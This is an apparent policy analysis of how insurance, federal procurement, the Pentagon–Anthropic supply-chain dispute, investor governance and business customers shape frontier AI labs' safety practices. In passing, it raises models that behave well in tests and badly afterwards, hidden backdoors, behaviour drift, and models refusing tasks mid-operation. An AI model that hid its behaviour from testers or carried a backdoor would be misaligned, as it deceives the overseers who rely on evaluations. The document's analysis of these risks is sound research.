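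These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI. The labs that build it cannot buy enough cover. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*), although another source told the newspaper that the figure was "significantly lower" (PYMNTS). OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money in a captive insurer, and Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself (Insurance Journal, 2025). An executive at Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but they fear a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once.

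Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The head of Testudo, a specialist insurer, says that the largest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

The specialist policies on sale are much smaller. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and AIUC also sell AI cover, and AIUC combines its policies with a safety standard for AI agents. Before offering such a policy, insurers often run the system through simulated tasks and count its mistakes. Hindustan Times calls this a de facto audit, though it mainly covers the ordinary failures that worry customers. AIUC also has ties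 to Anthropic. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, discloses that Kvist, who co-founded AIUC with Dattani, used to work at Anthropic, and that Dattani sits on the board of METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

Ordinary policies can also put some pressure on a developer. Insurers have begun to ask applicants for test results, records of human oversight and model cards, which are documents describing what a model can do. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that an insurer may later use this information to deny a claim, so a company that describes safeguards it doesn't have risks losing a payout. David Sacks suggested that the White House accord could be used in a similar way, with insurers sometimes refusing to cover executives over a safety problem that staff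 had reported internally. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that staff not report them.

### Why a rich lab can decline

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to buy insurance, and Trout's mandate is only a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI, and that they quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Some business customers already expect their suppliers to carry ordinary liability and cyber policies, but a developer can meet that expectation with a policy that excludes catastrophes.

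Without a mandate, an insurer can influence only companies that want its policy. A developer that dislikes the insurer's conditions can decline the policy and lose only the coverage, which matters little to a rich lab. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, more than six times the $20 billion that Trout considers the upper limit of commercial insurance. Google can rely on its own assets, and SSI has no customers to reassure. A start-up that needs a policy to win contracts is easier to influence, but it is less likely to be building the most dangerous models.

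A mandate would remove this choice for every developer it covered. To cover SSI, it would have to apply to anyone training a sufficiently powerful model, regardless of sales. Even then, an American mandate would have little power over a Chinese lab that only publishes its weights online.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

The most common objection to a mandate is that nobody can calculate a premium for an AI catastrophe. There are no past cases, and next year's models may pose new dangers. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 show how badly insurers can misjudge a new danger. Until then, they had usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped offering the cover or raised its price sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before.

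Trout replies that insurers fail mainly when they haven't thought of a danger, and do better when they know about it but are unsure how likely it is. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Catastrophic AI risk is now well known, and a law could make insurers study new scenarios regularly, as the US government's terrorism insurance programme does. Insurers can also test an AI model cheaply, which they can't do with a reactor meltdown.

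Testing could help insurers price some dangers. For example, an insurer could pay experts to try to steal a model's weights, and charge more if they succeeded. Testing is less convincing for misalignment, because a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. METR could not confidently rule that out at Anthropic, and an insurer would also have to guess.

However, an insurer can require a precaution without setting an accurate price. Cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication without knowing exactly how many attacks it prevents. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover any developer that kept its weights on poorly protected servers or released a model before outside testers had finished evaluating it. Schwarcz and Wolff would answer that insurers may pick the wrong precautions, though they concede that regulators face the same difficulty. An insurer can at least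 change its conditions at each renewal, while a legislature may take years to correct a mistake. But a mutual insurer would answer to the developers, because they would own it.

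## Government procurement conditions

A government can demand insurance, audits or tests without passing a law, by refusing to buy from any developer that lacks them. The purchasing agency writes the requirement into its tender, the document that invites companies to bid, and each bidder certifies that it complies. Bidding is voluntary, so a developer that refuses loses only the government's business, which is part of R in the earlier model.

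### What a false certificate costs

If a certificate is false, the agency can terminate the contract. The government can also debar the company, usually for up to three years, during which no federal agency will give it new contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the government based on a false certificate owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This gives an engineer who knows that a promised test never took place a strong reason to come forward, which raises p, the chance of punishment.

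Suppose a developer sells an agency a model for $200 million and falsely certifies that outsiders tested it. If a court finds that the untested model was worth half the price, the developer would owe $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The government would have to show that the certificate mattered to its decision to pay, which is difficult if officials knew about the missing tests and paid anyway. A promise to use "reasonable efforts" is also much harder to prove false than a promise to run a particular test.

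Presidents can use the same mechanism to enforce other policies they favor. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) describes the Trump administration's renewed efforts to use federal contracts to enforce its employment policies.

### When a condition reaches beyond the contract

As with the EU's rules, a test done for one buyer benefits everyone else who uses the same model. Conditions can also reach companies further up the supply chain, because a prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, has to pass some of its obligations on to its suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, does this through an AI clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the clause may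 make contractors answer for a model they don't control.

These conditions don't give a small contractor any power over a frontier developer. Commenting on an earlier draft of them, the law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met every requirement, even though it had bought access to the model through a click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate. Such a company can switch suppliers or accept the risk, but it can't make a developer like OpenAI change how it tests its models.

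The final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this, arguing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The rule is sensible for protecting data, but it may not bind a developer that supplies a model to run on another company's servers, because that developer may never handle the data.

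A procurement condition may not affect a developer's public models if the government buys a separate version. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers. Its terms of use allow things that the commercial terms forbid, including some offensive hacking, and its monitoring system can't block anything. Anthropic could change Claude Gov at the department's request without changing the public version. A requirement to secure the model weights would be harder to limit to Claude Gov if both versions come from the same underlying model.

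### What federal buyers ask for

The White House budget office sets the general policy. In two memoranda from April 2025, it told agencies to favour American AI, protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor, and test systems before using them for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. In a third, issued in December 2025 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI", it told agencies to require truthful and politically neutral answers in their contracts for language models.

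GSA's clause turns much of this into contract terms. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of "American AI Systems" from one of the April memoranda and would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a model "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's safety policy. GSA published it on March 6, a week after the administration moved against Anthropic for refusing similar terms. The June draft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version also dropped most of the language about ideology but still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

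The table combines terms described by FedScoop and by MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

| Term in the final clause | Main concern | Relevance to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make reasonable efforts to keep answers accurate and objective | Accuracy and neutrality | Little |
| Keep government data separate, and don't train on it without permission | Data rights | Little |
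| Prefer American systems, and disclose changes made for a foreign government | Foreign influence | Could expose some tampering |
| Report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours | Data security | Covers a theft of weights only if government data may be affected too |
| Provide means of human oversight and a record of an agent's steps | Control | Helps an agency catch a misbehaving agent in its own systems |
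| Report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails within seven days | Safety and bias | Direct, but the change may already have happened |
| Let the government test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time | Performance and safety | Depends on which tests officials choose |

The last two terms could matter for severe risks. A competent agency could test whether a model helps with biological weapons and stop using it if it does. But nothing in the table requires the developer to run such a test itself, secure its weights or admit an outside auditor. Suspension also stops only the government's own use, so the developer could keep selling the model to other customers.

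### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) set the most forceful condition in federal AI purchasing, and that condition required fewer restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputes.

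The Defense Department cleared Anthropic to work on Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

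Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, noted that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

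Amodei refused publicly on February 26, and Trump and Hegseth announced their bans the next day. Hegseth's ban barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

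Contractors reacted quickly. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-military agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin suspended the measures on March 26, so Anthropic never bore the full loss. In April the appeals court in Washington let the exclusion from Pentagon work continue under a second statute.

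### Why two courts disagreed

The Department of War relied on two statutes that define supply-chain risk differently. The D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the one with the broader definition, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252, California | FASCSA, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
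| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |
| Effect now | The court has blocked the designation | Claude remains excluded from Pentagon systems and contract work |

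According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without hostile intent, but held that the broader statute doesn't require such intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously."

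Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. Contractors may therefore use Claude outside their Pentagon work, and other agencies may buy it. But the exclusion covers anything a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", and it isn't clear whether that includes tools such as accounting software built on Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) predicts that some contractors will remove Claude altogether to be safe.

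*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on November 18 the administration opposed Anthropic's October 13 rehearing request, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. The request was still pending on November 20.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who builds an operation around a model needs to know it won't refuse halfway through. The appeals court noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had already blocked some requests from government users. Anthropic had also questioned whether its terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. So the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", in words quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.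 The department also argues from democratic authority. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Anthropic responds that the two limits existed only in the contract. It says it can't see what the military asks Claude and can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The blocked requests came from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The question about the operation was one executive's comment to a contractor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

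Lin found the evidence about installed models unrebutted, but that evidence doesn't resolve the appeals court's concern, because Anthropic could train new restrictions into the next version. However, the department tests each version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the department's record to explain why those tests wouldn't be enough. The argument from democratic authority is a good reason for the government to choose another supplier, which Anthropic accepted from the beginning, but a much weaker reason to tell other companies to stay away from Anthropic.

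### Which way a powerful buyer pushes

In this case the government used its position as a buyer to discourage safety practices, and the September ruling could extend that effect. The majority treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation. The same reasoning could cover Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which is a safeguard against catastrophic risk. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Even so, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

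Competition strengthens the effect because a supplier that keeps a limit loses business to one that doesn't. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. A supplier in Anthropic's position also learns that objecting in public is dangerous. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

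The Pentagon's own concerns support stricter testing. Michael warned in his memo of hidden biases, backdoors and models whose behaviour drifts, which are close to what safety researchers fear from misaligned AI. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. If so, the sensible response would be to require every supplier to admit outside testers who look for hidden behaviour. The department has the bargaining power to insist on this, but used it to demand usage permissions instead.

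### Audits and insurance as terms of sale

Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits and insurance conditions of federal purchasing. The audit requirements would be strictest for systems used in high-stakes fields such as health and defence. The insurance could be a general or specialized policy, as long as it explicitly covered AI-related risks.

Under a programme called FedRAMP, cloud services generally need a security assessment, usually by an accredited outside firm, before government agencies can put data on them. GSA's clause also lets contractors use existing audits and certificates as evidence that a subcontractor can handle government data. A safety audit would fit this existing system. GSA issued the current clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, without waiting for formal rulemaking, so it could add an audit requirement quickly, and a later administration could withdraw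 it just as quickly.

The effect of a procurement condition would depend on its terms. A contract that required only "an independent audit" would let developers pick a lenient auditor, as the White House accord does, so agencies would have to specify the assurance level and who may audit. Insurance cover for catastrophes is scarce, so an agency that required it might find no insurer willing to sell it and no developer able to bid.

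### Small contracts and very large companies

Federal contracts are tiny beside the revenue of the leading developers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, or $100 million a year if spread evenly over two years. At its pace for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earns about $44 billion a year, so $100 million is less than one day's revenue. Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. For Google's parent, Alphabet, $100 million is about 0.03% of annual revenue. Outside defence, several developers offered agencies their chatbots in 2025 for a dollar or less, which left the agencies almost no payments to withhold.

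A contract of this size can cover the cost of a cheap practice, such as sharing an existing audit report, but not an expensive one. If a required test delayed each release at a cost of $100 million, as in the earlier example, four releases during the contract would bring the cost of compliance to $400 million. The developer would keep at most $200 million of sales by complying, so one interested only in profit would give up the contract.

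The government has much more leverage over a developer when it can also stop other customers from buying the developer's products. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the full ban threatened at least 20 times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement. But most of that leverage came from the boycott that Lin held unlawful, so an agency could not safely impose the same penalty on a developer for lacking an audit. The pressure also did not make Anthropic give in. In November, with the narrower exclusion still in force, the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

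Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have no federal sales to lose. Chinese labs already face a preference for American systems. A congressional proposal to bar their open-weight models from federal contract work would give them even less reason to meet American agencies' requirements.

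## Investor pressure

Investors can withhold far more money from a frontier developer than a government buyer can. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its November listing, including a private sale of shares to six technology companies. That is more than 500 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Investors can use their money to put pressure on developers in four ways.

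| Channel | Who can use it | What it could make a developer do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on new money | Large investors and lenders, before they pay | Admit an auditor, or give an investor a board seat | The developer can take someone else's money |
| Votes and board seats | Holders of voting shares | Replace directors who neglect safety | Founders often hold most of the votes |
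| Shareholder proposals | Even small holders, at listed companies | Publish a report on a risk | The vote is usually only advisory |
| Suits over misleading statements | People who bought shares at a price that a false statement had inflated | Describe its safety practices truthfully | The law doesn't require any particular practice |

### Conditions attached to new money

An investor has the most leverage before handing over the money. A fund could refuse to buy shares until an outside auditor had examined the developer's security. If the developer declined, the lost funding would be part of R in the earlier model. Brundage and colleagues say that investors, among others, need a reliable way to verify promised safeguards, and they want investors to help pay for independent checks on the auditors.

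A developer with as much cash as Anthropic can turn such an investor away. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it may need investors again if its revenue grows more slowly than it expects.

Anthropic's largest corporate backers have reasons to want it to grow. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of its shares. They also sell it computing power, under contracts that thezvi puts at $110 billion for Amazon and $111 billion for Google. If Anthropic trained models more slowly, it would need their data centres less when those contracts ended.

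Investors' best-known intervention at a frontier lab reversed a decision by its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had fired him resigned. The dispute wasn't simply about safety, but it showed that investors could overpower a board with no legal duty to make them money. More recently, backers of Safe Superintelligence were rumoured to want a product, which would also mean moving faster.

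Lenders might be more cautious than shareholders, because they can lose their money if an accident ruins a developer but don't share in the profits if it succeeds. But loan terms usually restrict borrowing and asset sales, and have little to do with how a company tests its products.

Outsiders rarely learn what investors asked for. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's charter under which a secret list of decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred shareholders.

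### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to go public, sets out who chooses those directors.

Anthropic's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute that percentage. The founders can also give away most of their wealth without losing control, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic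 told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. The founders' share carries the right to fill the other three seats. Before the listing, the preferred shareholders elected one director, so investors have lost the only seat they controlled.

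Anthropic's trust has less power than its board majority suggests. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so its directors held three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. Thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

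The trust can also be overridden. In 2023, three people who had helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers, as a safeguard for investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that this might leave investors in charge whenever it mattered. thezvi reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would move the safeguard largely from investors to insiders. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

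The founders' control ends only if fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. After a departure left only two founders, public shareholders would therefore wait about a year and a half for the cancellation. Even then, the trust would keep its board majority because its share has no expiry date.

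Until that happens, public votes can decide the outcome only if the founders fail to reach a majority, in which case the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Seven founders can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but six could split three to three.

This structure was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds no founders' share in the first.

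The structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want more testing as well as from those who want it to skip a test. Four founders could defeat a proposal to require independent approval of each new model even if every outside shareholder voted for it. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's models were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Thezvi considers the filing less bold, reading it to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does. Public shareholders don't have enough votes to hold the company to either position.

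### Control at the other labs

| Company | Who controls the vote | What outside shareholders can win |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a little over half of the votes | Nothing the two founders jointly oppose |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% according to Webull | Nothing Zuckerberg opposes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, with about 85% | Nothing Musk opposes |
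| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors | Whatever they negotiate privately |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No controlling shareholder | Any vote, if a majority agrees |

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation when it restructured in October 2025. Under agreements made with the attorneys general of Delaware and California as part of the restructuring, its directors must disregard shareholders' profits when they decide questions of safety and security. Public officials, rather than investors, obtained this condition, and investors have kept funding the company even though they had the most to lose from it.

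Shareholders sometimes contest a founder's control in court. The Legal 500 reports that a plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control of Meta faces a challenge in Delaware. If the challenge succeeds, Meta's other shareholders might eventually gain real power, though they could use it to demand faster growth as easily as better safety.

Investors can also pay less for shares that give them little say. *Misalignment Under the Radar* cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies whose insiders have extra votes. The discount didn't deter Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might put some investors off, but its shares rose more than 34% on their first day.

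### How proposals about AI have fared

US rules have long let a shareholder who has held at least $2,000 of a listed company's stock for three years put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The board can usually ignore the result, but strong support for a proposal embarrasses the directors and may lead large investors to oppose them.

In 2025 a shareholder proposal asked Alphabet for information about how it checks its effects on human rights. CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* reports that the proposal won 4.5% of all votes and an estimated 11.9% of independent shareholders' votes. If no insider supported it, independent shareholders cast about 38% of the votes (4.5 divided by 11.9), so it would have failed even if all of them had backed it.

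In 2026, investors made another proposal, asking Alphabet to report on how it oversees governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Alphabet opposed it, calling another report "duplicative", and one of the investors behind it complained that the company had refused to meet them. Signatories managing $1.15 trillion then wrote to Alphabet, objecting among other things that it had removed limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in 2025. They held only about $2.2 billion of its shares, less than 0.1% of the company. A Pentagon official has confirmed that the military will expand its use of Google's Gemini.

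Shareholder proposals have better prospects at companies without a controlling founder. In December 2024 about 36% of the votes at Microsoft backed a proposal for a report on how it obtains data to train AI. A year later its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on human rights risks. In 2026 a proposal asking how Amazon would keep its climate commitments while building data centres for AI won less support than a similar one had the year before, according to Exame's *Acionistas cobram explicações de gigantes de tecnologia sobre IA e clima* (2026).

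In May 2026, investors holding $800 million of Meta stock asked the company's board to study linking executives' pay to child safety. A New Mexico court had just imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, partly for misleading statements about safety (Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety*, 2026). In August, after resisting shareholder activists on the subject for years, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Meta could safely ignore shareholder votes, but legal claims had cost it a great deal of money.

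Although these proposals lost, boards may still have learned from them what worries shareholders, as supporters argue. The proposals raised concerns about surveillance, training data, children and energy. None would have required a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities, secure its weights or admit an outside auditor.

### Suits over false safety claims

Securities law applies to a developer even if its founders control the votes. Under the main US antifraud rule, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to them. They must have traded at a price the false statement affected and lost money when the truth came out. The rule also covers private share sales, but a listed company makes many more public statements and has many more investors who can sue over them.

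A stricter rule applies to the document a company files to go public. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering need to show only that the filing contained an important false statement or omission, not that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Their losses are measured from the offering price of $83, so a fall from $111.50 to $90 would give them no claim under this rule. If the price fell to $63 because of a false safety claim, the loss on 980 million shares could reach $19.6 billion. The banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to check a developer's safety claims before it goes public.

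Companies protect themselves by listing what might go wrong. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages and include a warning that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Such a warning can mislead investors if it describes a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data on its Google+ social network, but its parent Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue over this, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

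By that measure, securities law has more force than the state transparency laws. If a developer would have to pay $350 million when punished for lying about a $100 million test, running the test would cost it less than lying as long as the chance of punishment was above 29%. However, insurers may pay part of a settlement, and the company's current shareholders bear the rest.

The law restricts silence much less. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that saying nothing breaches the main antifraud rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A separate rule requires listed companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of a model's weights would probably qualify, but a developer's own model breaking into another company might not, because the rule covers damage to the developer's systems and data. So a listed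 lab could have an incident like the one at Hugging Face without a clear duty to report it.

Judges also dismiss suits over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", since no reasonable investor relies on them. This gives developers another reason, besides California's SB 53, to avoid precise promises. Amodei's pledge to take as long as necessary would be hard to sue over, because an investor would have to prove that he didn't mean it. Most securities suits about AI have concerned its commercial potential, such as a 2025 case against Apple over delayed improvements to its Siri assistant. Advocacy groups have accused Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe, according to Moran, but that accusation doesn't depend on investors' losses.

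### Owners of the whole market

If a developer rushes a risky release, its shareholders profit if it succeeds and can lose no more than their shares are worth if it fails. An investor with small stakes in several labs can absorb even that loss, so diversification can weaken the case for caution at any single lab.

Diversification can also have the opposite effect on an investor large enough to own shares in nearly every listed company. Such a "universal owner" can't escape a disaster that damages the whole economy, and it gains nothing when one of its companies takes sales from another. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion releases a model six weeks early and takes $260 million of profit from listed rivals. Releasing early also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the developer and $20 trillion of other companies' value.

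| Expected change (millions of dollars) | Owner of the developer alone | Owner of 1% of every listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's extra profit | +260 | +2.6 |
| Rivals' lost profit | 0 | −2.6 |
| Risk to the developer | −20 | −0.2 |
| Risk to other companies | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | +240 | −2.2 |

The universal owner should oppose the early release unless faster AI would raise profits across the economy by more than $220 million. It might also favour early release if the sales came from a private rival that it didn't own. No investment pays anything after human extinction, so even a universal owner's financial losses would reflect much less than the full harm.

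Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, is nearly a universal owner and has sometimes acted like one. It backed the 2026 proposal on governments' use of Alphabet's technology (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). It also supported the human rights proposal that Microsoft's shareholders rejected in 2025, though neither proposal was about catastrophic risk.

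Other investors are asking when AI spending will become profitable. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the labs themselves see risks, perhaps existential ones, in the pace of development, but the group's proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle ask about the returns on AI spending. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) cites about $220 billion of planned capital spending this year and negative free cash flow of $42 billion over the past twelve months. A board that took these concerns seriously might build fewer data centres, which would slow development, or it might rush products to market.

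BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage index funds that own a share of almost every large company, so the universal-owner argument should apply to their clients. Exame reports that the three managers have retreated from pressing companies on climate change, another danger to the whole economy. They pay the full cost of a campaign, but because they earn only a small fee on the assets they manage, nearly all of the benefit goes to their clients and everyone else. Together they hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft, so if they had opposed a proposal that received 36% support, switching their votes would give it a majority.

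## Demand from business customers

A business customer that objects to a developer's practices can stop paying it without winning a shareholder vote or waiting for a regulator. OpenAI gets about half of its revenue from businesses, so it has reason to respond to their demands. How much this pressure improves safety depends on what customers ask for.

### Questionnaires, certificates and contracts

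Before signing a contract, a large company usually sends a new supplier a security questionnaire about where the supplier stores data, which employees can see it and how quickly the supplier reports a breach. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* finds that specialist purchasing staff are among the decision-makers in 53% of business purchases of all kinds.

The developer fills in the questionnaire itself, so buyers also ask for evidence from outsiders. The usual documents say little about severe risks.

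| Document | Who examines the developer | What they examine | Dangerous capabilities or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The buyer, mostly from the developer's own answers | Data handling, access, response to breaches | Only if the buyer adds questions |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Security controls and, if the developer chooses, availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 2" report tests the controls over several months | No |
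| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages information security | No, though it can cover the storage of model weights |
| ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | How the company manages AI: policies, responsibilities, and assessments of risks and impacts | Only as far as the company's own risk assessment does |

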